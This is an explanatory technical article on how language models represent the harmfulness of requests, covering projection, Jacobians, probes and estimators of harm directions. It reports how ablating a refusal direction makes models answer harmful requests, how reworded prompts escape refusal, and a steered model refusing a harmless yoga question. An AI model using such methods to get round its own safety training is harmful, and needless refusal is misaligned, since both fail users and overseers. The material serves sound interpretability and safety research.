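# Harmful-semantics subspaces in language models: definition, estimation and propagation through the layers

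## Hidden states, layers and subspaces

A harmful-semantics subspace is a small set of directions in a large language model's internal vectors along which the model represents how harmful a request is. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs. It is relevant to safety training, the fine-tuning that teaches a chat model to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is a reworded or extended version of a refused prompt that the model answers. In a jailbreak, either the internal vectors don't represent the prompt's harm, or they do and the model still doesn't refuse. Distinguishing these cases requires some linear algebra and an understanding of how the model computes the vectors.

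### One prompt through the layers

When a user asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, "How do I pick a lock?", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt has about seven, plus some that the chat format puts around every user message. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers revise it, according to the sizes listed in *jspace-lenses*, a set of files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector the model holds for it after that layer.

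Llama models are pre-norm transformers. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, write one layer of such a model as six steps, where X stands for the hidden states of all tokens, stacked as the rows of a matrix:

1. Normalisation, P = N(X). Each row goes to a standard size. RMSNorm divides the row by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain; LayerNorm subtracts the row's mean first.
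2. Attention, O = Attn(P). Information moves between tokens.
3. Residual addition, Z = X + O.
4. A second normalisation, Q = N′(Z), with gains of its own.
5. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), M = MLP(Q). This is a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately.
6. Residual addition again, X′ = Z + M. The next layer starts from X′.

"Pre-norm" means that the model normalises the inputs to attention and the MLP, while the additions in steps 3 and 6 use the unscaled X and Z. The model normalises once more after the last layer. The unembedding matrix then turns the last token's row into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model draws the first token of its reply from these, so the hidden state at the last token of the prompt bears most directly on whether the reply opens as an answer or as a refusal. Most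 of the experiments on harm and refusal therefore use that hidden state.

Attention (step 2) is the only step in which one token's vector can affect another's. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes attention as several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a value vector for every token, takes a weighted sum of those vectors over the current token and the ones before it, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. If the word "lock" affects the vector at the end of the prompt, one or more heads have moved information about it there.

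Elhage and colleagues gave the running sum its usual name, the residual stream. At any depth, it is the embedding plus the output of every attention and MLP block so far, and it does no processing itself. What one block adds therefore stays until another block adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw only hints of such deletion, and the models they analyzed had at most two layers and no MLPs. But the additive structure comes from the architecture, so it holds for models of any size.

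### Directions, subspaces and projection

A hidden state is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The inner product of two vectors, ⟨a, b⟩, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If it is zero, the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles). A direction is a vector of length one, and the inner product of a hidden state with a direction is the state's coordinate along it.

A subspace contains every vector that one can build by adding multiples of a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line through zero, and two give a plane. Its orthogonal complement contains every vector at right angles to the whole subspace. Projection onto a subspace keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and drops the part that lies in the complement.

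In two dimensions, let the direction be u = (0.6, 0.8) and the vector h = (2, 1). Their inner product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the projection of h onto the line through u is 2u = (1.2, 1.6). The remainder is (0.8, −0.6). Its inner product with u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the two are orthogonal. The squared lengths of the projection and the remainder are 4 and 1, which add up to 5, the squared length of h.

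The same method works with more directions. If u₁ to uᵣ are orthogonal unit vectors that span the subspace U, then the projection of v onto U is ⟨v, u₁⟩u₁ + … + ⟨v, uᵣ⟩uᵣ, and subtracting that sum from v gives the part in the complement. Ablation is this subtraction carried out on hidden states while the model runs. The formulas also apply to a whole prompt if the hidden states of its tokens are joined into one vector. For seven tokens of 4,096 numbers each, that vector has 28,672 numbers. A three-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space has a complement of 4,093 dimensions, so a hidden state can change in many ways without changing its projection onto the subspace.

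All this assumes a definition of orthogonality, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that training does not determine one. Multiplying the vectors of all output words by an invertible matrix, and the final hidden states by the matching inverse, leaves every probability unchanged but can change the angles. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but doubling their first entries makes their inner product 3. Park and colleagues propose a different inner product that makes concepts orthogonal when they can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman.

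There is still some reason to use the ordinary inner product. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that RMSNorm measures ordinary length from the zero vector, so zero and length both have a role in the computation. Most work on harm and refusal uses the ordinary inner product without comment, so the angles between directions in that work depend partly on the model and partly on the choice of inner product.

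### The Jacobian and its transpose

Layers are nonlinear, but a matrix closely approximates how a small change in a layer's input changes its output. This matrix is the Jacobian, which contains the layer's first derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j.

For example, a toy block with a residual addition could turn (x, y) into (x, y) + (y², 0). It maps (1, 1) to (2, 1). The first output number, x + y², changes at rate 1 with x and at rate 2y with y, which is 2 at this point. The second, y, changes at rate 0 with x and 1 with y. The Jacobian J at (1, 1) therefore has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1).

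Multiplying an input direction by J gives the corresponding output direction, an operation called the push-forward. The input direction v = (0, 1) becomes Jv = (2, 1), so a step of 0.1 in y should change the output by (0.2, 0.1). The true change is (0.21, 0.1). The error of 0.01 shrinks with the square of the step. A statement holds "to first order" when its only errors are of this kind.

The transpose Jᵀ, which has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), carries sensitivities from the output back to the input, an operation called the pull-back. If only the first output number matters, the output direction is g = (1, 0). Then Jᵀg = (1, 2), which means that the sensitivity of that number is one unit per unit of x and two per unit of y. The two operations satisfy ⟨Jv, g⟩ = ⟨v, Jᵀg⟩, so comparing the change with the sensitivity gives the same result at the output as at the input. In the example, both sides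 equal 2.

However, pulling back does not undo pushing forward. Pushing (0, 1) forward gives (2, 1), but applying Jᵀ to (2, 1) gives (2, 5). Pushing forward also does not preserve right angles. The input directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but their push-forwards (1, 0) and (2, 1) are not. J also depends on the point where it is evaluated, and at y = 0 it is the identity matrix.

Multiplying by the Jacobians of successive layers in order carries a subspace forward, and multiplying by their transposes in reverse order pulls a direction back. Chen and colleagues carry the harmful-semantics subspace forward from the input and pull a final-layer direction back to the layer the subspace has reached. The final-layer direction serves as a proxy for answering rather than refusing.

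In a real model such as Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian from one token's hidden state to a later one has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, nearly 17 million. Reverse-mode differentiation, the usual method, can pull back one direction without computing the full matrix, but computing the full matrix takes one backward pass for every output coordinate. This is now feasible, and *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports exact Jacobians from the middle block to the last for four models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, with 768 matrices for each model.

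The "lens" of that title is a tool that averages such Jacobians over many prompts and positions. Its formula, given in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), is an example of a pull-back. Multiplying the output vector of a word such as "sorry" by the final gains and then by the transposed average Jacobian gives the direction at an earlier layer that favours this word. The averaging has a drawback, however. Mackey and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, one can alter the average Jacobian without altering the model's outputs on real text, because the matrix also covers directions that lead away from any hidden state the model reaches. They trained a small add-on that erased concepts from the lens's readout in this way.

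### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that neural networks represent features of their input, such as harmfulness, as directions in the space of hidden states. The standard example, which predates transformers, is that the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" roughly equals the vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man". Mackey and colleagues give the modern version, in which a hidden state is a positively weighted sum of a few concept vectors from a very large set. The hidden state for "Paris" might combine the vectors for France, capital cities and art, but not baseball. Since the concepts probably outnumber the dimensions, their vectors can at best be nearly orthogonal, so projecting a hidden state onto one of them also picks up traces of others.

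Park and colleagues separate three things that people mean by the hypothesis. Applied to harmfulness, the subspace reading is that the differences between harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts all lie along a common line. The measurement reading is that a linear probe can classify a prompt as harmful or harmless from a hidden state. The intervention reading is that adding a fixed vector to the hidden states makes the model treat the prompt as more harmful and changes nothing else. Using their inner product, they prove that the three coincide, but only for the representation just before the output scores. At middle layers the three can differ. Zou and colleagues, in *Representation Engineering* (2023), used several methods to extract directions for utility, meaning how pleasant a described situation is. Strengthening or suppressing the direction that classified best had little or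 no effect on the model's behaviour.

Support for the linear representation hypothesis depends on how strong a version is claimed. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples to the claim that every feature is a direction. For instance, language models place the days of the week on a circle. The weaker claim, that some features are directions, has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues object that hardly any result could refute it. They want each claim tied to a model, a layer, a definition of the feature and a dataset. They illustrate this with a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The model encoded whose piece was on each square, but linear probes recovered this with 99% accuracy when pieces were labelled "mine" or "yours" and only 62 to 75% when they were labelled black or white. *The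 Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family".

The Othello result is a reason to be careful with "harmful", a label that people chose. Chen and colleagues at least don't require one direction to work for every prompt, since they let the subspace differ from input to input.

### The early findings on harm and refusal

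Two findings from 2023 and 2024 started the work on harmful-semantics subspaces. The first is that a linear rule can separate harmful from harmless prompts in the hidden states. Zou and colleagues paired 64 harmful instructions with 64 harmless ones and computed the difference between each pair's hidden states in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. The main axis of these differences classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy. They then extended the prompts in two ways. One got the model to answer harmful requests about half the time, and the other in the vast majority of cases. Accuracy stayed above 90% in both, so the model did not answer because it had lost this signal.

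Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, repeated the exercise at each layer of models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the last token's hidden state. On the embedding, both did little better than guessing, as expected in the chat format, where every prompt ends in the same token. After the first few layers, accuracy passed 95%. It was about the same for base models, which have had no safety training, so the distinction must come from pre-training on ordinary text. However, the harmful prompts came from published test sets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones, so the classifiers may have learned differences in style as well as harm.

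The second finding is that changing hidden states along a single direction can change whether a model refuses a request. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each layer, and for each token that the chat format puts after the instruction, they averaged the hidden states over 128 harmful prompts and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. For each model, they kept the resulting vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. Ablating its direction at every layer and token made the models answer harmful requests that they had nearly always refused before. Adding the vector at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that the information could be dangerous.

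This was stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it came from changing the hidden states and observing the replies. But it did not establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues computed it from the same contrast that Zou and colleagues had used for harm, then selected it for its effect on refusal, so it could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Later, *HARC* (2026) reported that the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B differ most in the late layers, and *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) treated refusal as a subspace of several dimensions rather than a single direction.

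## What makes a subspace sensitive to harmful semantics

Researchers define the harmful-semantics subspace in three ways. The separation definition uses the directions that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The intervention definition uses the directions whose removal or addition changes the model's judgement of harm. The sensitivity definition uses the only directions in which a small change has a first-order effect on that judgement. These definitions can give different subspaces in the same model, so whether a direction such as the one Arditi and colleagues found represents harm depends on the definition.

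### Separation

Testing for separation requires only labelled prompts and a classifier. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained one linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to racial hate, on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes' weight vectors span the paper's harmfulness subspace. The probes classified about 90% of held-out prompts correctly.

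However, more than one direction usually separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. When Shah and colleagues ablated each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe was also accurate. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compared two directions, computed by different procedures, in four chat models. The two directions pointed different ways, but each ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 91 to 99% of the time.

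A direction can also separate the classes through something other than harm. Suppose that x₁ measures how dangerous the requested act is, x₂ measures how hostile the wording is, and the model's judgement of harm is s = x₁. In the training data, harmful prompts lie near (1, 3) and harmless ones near (0, 0), because the harmful prompts also use hostile words. Taking the difference between the two averages, (1, 3), as the direction gives each prompt the score x₁ + 3x₂. Harmful prompts score about 10 and harmless ones about 0, so a classifier with a threshold of 5 separates them perfectly. But it flags the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?", which lies at (0, 3) and scores 9. It also misses a politely worded request for something dangerous, which lies at (1, 0) and scores 1. The model's judgement is right about both, since s doesn't depend on the wording.

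*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025) found similar errors in probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from their training datasets, but they flagged 40 to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set with many questions like the one about Python. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8 to 37% of the resulting prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased these harmless prompts, the probes recognised 83 to 100% of them as harmless, so most of the errors came from phrasing.

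The same models did much better when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a prompt was safe. Three models were right at least 96.5% of the time on HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests. Probes on those models, trained on other datasets, caught only 2 to 43% of the requests. The models' answers therefore can't have depended on the probes' directions alone. But Wang and colleagues didn't ask the models about the XSTest prompts or the ones with replaced content, so hostile wording may affect the models' judgement as well.

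### Intervention

Testing a direction by intervention requires a measure of the model's judgement of harm that is separate from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) appended a question to each instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". A vector that only makes the model refuse should push the answer towards "No", while one that makes the instruction look harmful should push it towards "Certainly".

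When Zhao and colleagues then steered harmless instructions with their harm direction, the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless instructions, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". The refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". The harm direction also made the models refuse harmless instructions when no question followed, so it did more than favour affirmative answers. The effect on the answers depends on the forced choice, however. In a reply to readers, Zhao and colleagues said that without it, a model steered towards refusal may ignore the question and decline to answer.

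Zhao and colleagues found their direction by separation, and it also passed a test by intervention. The result for Shah and colleagues' subspace was less clear. When they ablated all 55 directions in five layers, the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts went from 0.89 to 0.91. If the ablation had stopped the model from recognising harm, we would expect it to refuse less often and this share to fall. By contrast, steering along the main axis of the subspace had a large effect, and the strongest steering made every response safe. Ablation may have had little effect because the hidden states still contained information about harm, as the second set of probes suggests. The experiment also tests the intervention definition only indirectly, because Shah and colleagues used a separate classifier to judge the responses and did not measure the model's own judgement of the prompts.

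Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared all three approaches in one model, for truth rather than harm. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". Their candidate directions were the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions. They ranked these features by alignment with the weights of a truth probe, and again by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, though this is more than the 2 or so expected by chance.

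Ablating 16 to 54 features that ranked high for both the probe and the gradient changed the answer on 13 to 27% of statements. Ablating the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. As expected, the gradient helped to predict the effect of ablation, because it estimates what a small intervention will do. The weak effect of the features that ranked high only for the probe is more informative, because the probe depended on them heavily.

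### The subspace field

Chen and colleagues give the sensitivity definition as an assumption, the first in their theory. The input X is the matrix of a prompt's token embeddings, treated as one long vector. Chen and colleagues assume that there is an open region of such inputs on which the model's reading of harm matches the attacker's harmful aim. For every X in the region there is a nonzero subspace U(X), and the model's reading of harm responds at first order only to changes in U(X). The harm-preserving changes form the orthogonal complement:

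P(X) = U(X)^⊥ = {ΔX : ⟨V, ΔX⟩ = 0 for every V in U(X)}

A change with components in both U(X) and P(X) alters the reading, but only through its component in U(X). Chen and colleagues search the harm-preserving changes for refusal-escape directions, which alter refusal.

Because of the condition on the region, the definition covers only prompts that the model represents as harmful and answers anyway. If the model answers a reworded harmful prompt because it represents the prompt as harmless, that prompt lies outside the region.

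Chen and colleagues do not derive U(X) from anything more basic, but calculus suggests an interpretation. Suppose that the model's estimate of harm is a differentiable function s(X). A small change ΔX changes s by about ⟨∇s, ΔX⟩, where the gradient ∇s is the vector of first derivatives of s. Only changes orthogonal to ∇s leave s unchanged to first order, so U(X) is the line spanned by ∇s. If the estimate consists of several numbers, such as the severity of the harm and the user's apparent intent, U(X) is the span of their gradients.

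For example, let s = x₁ + x₁x₂, where x₁ could be how dangerous a subject is and x₂ how much practical detail the prompt asks for. The detail matters only when the subject is dangerous. The gradient of s is (1 + x₂, x₁). At the origin it is (1, 0), so a small change in x₂ does not change s. At (1, 1) it is (2, 1), which is 26.6 degrees from the gradient at the origin.

### Why one global subspace is not enough

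In this example, using the subspace computed at the origin for every input would wrongly classify x₂ as harm-preserving at (1, 1), where raising x₂ by 0.1 raises s from 2 to 2.1. Chen and colleagues use a field, which assigns a subspace to each input, because a language model is highly nonlinear and the directions that affect harmful semantics may therefore vary with the prompt.

A field also makes it possible to follow a complete rewording, which is a long series of small changes. If a path runs in a harm-preserving direction at every point, s stays constant along it because its rate of change is always zero. For example, s equals 2 everywhere on the curve x₁(1 + x₂) = 2, which runs from (1, 1) to (2, 0). Moving in a fixed direction can change s, even if that direction is harm-preserving at the starting point. The harm-preserving direction at (1, 1) is (1, −2). A tenth of that step lowers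 s by only 0.02, but the full step ends at (2, −1), where s is 0.

There is evidence that real models behave like this, although it concerns concepts in general and not harm specifically. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they computed the direction that best promotes its words, to first order, in each of eight neutral contexts. In early layers, the directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly orthogonal. In later layers, their cosine similarity was higher but stayed below 0.2 in most models. When a direction from one context was used in another, it was at most 40% as well aligned with the concept as the direction computed there. The formula for these directions also corrects for how strongly each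 direction moves the output as a whole, so they are not plain gradients.

Even if the field varies this much, one vector can steer many prompts, as Zhao and colleagues found, without being close to the best direction for any of them. To first order, a step of length α changes s by α·c·|∇s|, where c is the cosine similarity between the step and the gradient. With c = 0.2, a step five times as long has the same effect as a step along the gradient. Successful steering with a fixed vector is therefore weak evidence for a global subspace. The vector can also have the opposite effect where c is negative. Shafran and Geva found that adding a concept's vector suppressed the concept in badly aligned contexts.

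### Limits of the definition

The main gap in the sensitivity definition is that it doesn't specify s. It could be a probe's score, the model's answer when asked whether a prompt could cause harm, or the model's tendency to produce words such as "illegal" and "dangerous", which *J-Anchor* (2026) uses to build a harmfulness subspace. Each choice has its own gradients and so its own U(X). If s is a probe's score, the probe's mistakes also carry over into U(X). In the example with hostile wording, the gradient of the classifier's score is (1, 3) at every point, so the sensitivity definition would give the same misleading direction as separation.

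Chen and colleagues avoid probes in their experiments because a probe's validity would be another source of uncertainty. For each pair of a harmful prompt and its reworded version, they pull the target-behaviour direction, their proxy for answering or refusing, back to the original harmful prompt. They use the resulting line as the harmful-semantics subspace for the whole path between the two prompts. They argue that an aligned model should decide whether to answer a plainly harmful prompt mainly by its harm. Their choice makes sensitivity to harm and to refusal identical at that prompt by construction, and a fixed line also lacks the guarantee that a field would give. They describe it as a reference choice and call for more independent ones, such as probes or contrasts between harmful and benign prompts, once researchers have shown that these are stable and have a causal interpretation.

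The definition is also limited to first-order effects. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real model's sensitivity to harm may also depend on higher-order or nonlocal structure in the input. This matters for text because replacing a word means jumping from one embedding to another, with no text in between. The gradient can also vanish. In the example s = x₁ + x₁x₂, the gradient is zero at (0, −1), so U(X) would have no dimensions there, a case that Chen and colleagues exclude by assumption.

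U(X), unlike the harm-preserving set, also depends on the choice of inner product. At the point (1, 1), small steps along (1, −2) preserve s under any inner product. The direction orthogonal to (1, −2) is (2, 1) under the ordinary inner product, but (1, 1) under one that gives the first coordinate double weight. Claims about which changes preserve harm are therefore more secure than claims about which direction represents it.

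Every version of the definition takes its notion of harm from either people's labels or the policy that shaped the model's training. Shah and colleagues used a taxonomy that classes erotic text and adult-themed humour as harmful, according to *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026). Their results include a category called "Tax Planning". Lee and colleagues note a similar problem with gender, which one team studied through word pairs such as "king" and "queen" and another through biased sentences about nurses, so the two may not have studied the same feature.

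People also disagree about individual prompts. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix and agreed with the original label in 72.5% of cases. They changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Some disagreements are mistakes. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), which examined AI annotators, traces others to ambiguous policies and to differences in values, for example over whether factual answers about sexual behaviour are safe.

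## Estimating the subspace from labelled prompts

Most published harm directions follow the separation definition. Researchers compute them from one hidden state per labelled prompt, recorded at a chosen layer and token. Several estimators exist, and they can give very different directions from the same hidden states.

### Difference of means

The simplest estimator subtracts the average hidden state of the harmless prompts, μ₀, from the average for the harmful ones, μ₁:

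δ = μ₁ − μ₀

Arditi et al. and Zhao et al. used this method, and *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) calls it the standard construction. The method has no settings to tune and needs little data. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reported no gain beyond 50 prompts per class.

A related method finds the main axis of the differences within matched pairs of prompts. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a version that first subtracts the average difference. The sign of the resulting axis is arbitrary, so researchers use the labels to set it. Subtracting the average can also remove the consistent difference that researchers are looking for. For example, if three pairs have the differences (2, 1), (2, 3) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 1). Subtracting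 it leaves (0, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), so the main axis is (0, 1) and the consistent difference in the first coordinate is lost. Varying the order of subtraction from pair to pair avoids this, because the average is then close to zero.

The main weakness of the mean difference is that it does not account for how much hidden states vary within each class. A coordinate can differ a lot between the two averages and still poorly indicate whether a prompt is harmful, because it also varies with the prompt's length or wording.

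### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes this variation into account. It looks for the direction w that makes the gap between the two averages as large as possible relative to the spread within the classes. If S is the within-class covariance matrix, LDA maximises (w·δ)² / (wᵀSw), and the solution is

w ∝ S⁻¹δ

Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within a class. The method assumes both classes have the same covariance. If they are also Gaussian, no other linear score separates them better.

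For example, let the mean difference be (2, 1). Within each class, the first coordinate has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The mean-difference direction is 26.6 degrees from the first axis. LDA divides each coordinate of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance, which gives (0.5, 4), a direction 82.9 degrees from the first axis. The class averages are 1.24 standard deviations apart along the mean-difference direction and 2.24 apart along the LDA direction. With Gaussian classes of equal size and a threshold halfway between the averages, the mean-difference direction classifies 73% of prompts correctly and the LDA direction 87%.

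The two directions are 56 degrees apart, but both are valid. The mean difference describes how harmful prompts differ from harmless ones on average, and projecting onto the LDA direction gives the best score for telling them apart.

Ablating the mean-difference direction makes the two averages coincide, so a linear classifier has nothing left to use, whereas ablating the LDA direction leaves them 0.94 standard deviations apart. This may partly explain why Shah and colleagues could train accurate new probes after ablating the old ones. By contrast, when *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* removed the mean difference and fitted a new direction, the new one ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones (chance is 50%) only 60% of the time with one way of combining tokens and 78% with another.

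The erasure method LEACE uses both directions. In the example, it measures a hidden state's coordinate along the LDA direction and subtracts a matching multiple of (2, 1). *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) compared LEACE with logistic regression for finding a subspace that represents the gender of people described in short biographies, using BERT, an older language model. A new classifier could recover gender from either method's subspace as well as from the full vectors. But the part of the vectors outside the logistic-regression subspace also contained a lot of information about gender, while the part outside the LEACE subspace contained almost none.

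### Shrinkage

LDA needs the inverse of S, which often does not exist. With 200 prompts and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the estimated covariance matrix has a rank of at most 198, so it assigns zero variance to thousands of directions. Shrinkage replaces S with

S* = (1 − α)S + αmI

where m is the average variance per coordinate, I is the identity matrix and α is between 0 and 1. The Ledoit-Wolf method computes α from the data. At α = 1, every direction has the same variance, and LDA gives the mean difference. In the example, α = 0.5 gives a direction at 52.2 degrees. Shrinkage makes the result worse there, because the example assumes that S is known exactly. With few prompts, it prevents LDA from relying on directions whose variance looks small only by chance.

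### The logistic probe

A logistic probe models the probability that a prompt is harmful as σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Training adjusts w and b to maximize the probability of the observed labels, and the trained w is the harm direction. If the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, w approaches the LDA direction as the number of prompts grows.

With few prompts, the data don't determine w. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear rule can almost always separate 200 prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Many weight vectors then fit equally well, and the training settings determine which one training produces. Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is therefore no evidence that w represents harm.

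The logistic and mean-difference directions are often similar. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. The average cosine similarity was 0.94 to 0.99 in three of the four cases. For honesty in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more, it was 0.80, an angle of about 37 degrees.

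### Comparing the estimators on harm

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) tested several estimators inside a detector for harmful prompts in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*. At each layer, the detector projects the last token's hidden state onto that layer's harm direction. A small network then classifies the prompt from seven summaries of these projections. They trained the detector on WildGuardMix and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that it flags.

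| Direction | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA with shrinkage | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| Mean difference | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| Main axis of variation among harmful prompts | 85.4 | 85.1 | 88.1 |
| Random | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

LDA beat the mean difference by 0.5 to 0.8 points, much less than the example might suggest. But the detector scored 77 to 80 even with random directions, so its F1 score is not a sensitive measure of how good a direction is. In a second comparison using only the last layer, LDA beat logistic regression by 0.2 to 1.9 points on four models.

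Regularising the covariance made a much bigger difference. With 100 training samples, LDA scored 79.6 with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage and 52.1 without regularisation. Mohammad and Bayazıt got a higher score, 81.7, by adding a small fixed constant to every variance, although they write that Ledoit-Wolf is particularly useful with so few samples. Leaving out regularisation lowered the score about as much with the full training set, which is surprising because that set has more than 10,000 prompts, enough for the covariance matrix to have an inverse.

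### Stacking several directions

All the estimators so far give one direction per pair of classes. To get a subspace, researchers can estimate a direction for each kind of harm, as in the 55-probe study by Shah and colleagues, and stack the directions as the columns of a matrix W. Singular value decomposition writes W as UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are orthogonal directions, and the singular values in Σ give the length that each contributes. The effective rank is the smallest m for which

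(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ

where τ is the share of squared length to keep. The first m columns of U span the estimated subspace.

For example, the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Their squared singular values are 1.8 and 0.2, so the first singular direction, at 18.4 degrees, accounts for 90% of their total squared length. The effective rank is 1 if τ is 0.9 and 2 if τ is 0.95. Longer vectors count for more, which is a problem for logistic probes because the length of w depends on the training settings. Scaling every vector to length one avoids this.

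Comparing every kind of harm with the same harmless prompts can also make the mean differences look related when the categories are not. Suppose the average hidden states for fraud, violence and harmless prompts are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are orthogonal. The two mean differences are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.5. With 55 such categories, the first singular direction would account for about half of the differences' total squared length. A low effective rank can therefore come partly from the shared comparison set.

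### Selecting sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder, like the one Tiwari and colleagues used, provides a ready-made list of candidate directions, its features. A feature's activation is its weight in the sum that approximates the hidden state. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, used one in SAILS, a method for safety training. They build a subspace in four steps:

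1. Record the activations on examples of safe and unsafe responses.
2. For each feature, compute the absolute gap between its average activations in the two sets, and keep the features with the largest gaps.
3. Stack the directions of these features and keep enough principal components to hold 80% of their variance.
4. Convert the components into orthogonal unit vectors.

The estimated subspace initialises a small trainable addition to the model's weights. Because the model responds differently to the two classes of prompts, the subspace may represent refusal as well as harm.

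Wang, Ma and colleagues also prove a result about how well such a method recovers a subspace. They assume that a hidden state is a weighted sum of concept directions plus noise, and that r of the concepts are relevant to safety. The directions of these r concepts span the true subspace. The recovery error is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the difference between the projection matrices onto the true and estimated subspaces.

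For a single mean difference, the error is exactly √(r − 1). The mean difference lies inside the true subspace, but it covers only one of the r dimensions. For the sparse-autoencoder method, the error is at most

2√r·ν / (σ₀ − √r·ν)

where ν bounds the distance between each learned direction and the true one, and σ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the true directions, which is small when they are nearly dependent. With r = 10, σ₀ = 0.5 and ν = 0.01, the bound is 0.14, while a single mean difference has an error of 3. But with ν = 0.1 the bound is 3.4, so the theorem no longer guarantees any advantage.

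The proof depends on strong assumptions. Every concept irrelevant to safety must have exactly the same average in both classes. Each concept needs its own feature that responds only weakly to other concepts, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error must be small. The cutoff in step 2 must fall between the gaps of the relevant features and those of the irrelevant ones. The first assumption rules out confounds. If the unsafe responses contain more numbered lists, for instance, a feature for numbered lists will have a large gap and may enter the subspace.

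The comparison also favours sparse autoencoders less than it seems to, because it compares one mean difference with a method that may return many vectors. Under the same assumptions, every mean difference lies in the true subspace, so r linearly independent ones, computed from different mixes of examples, would span it.

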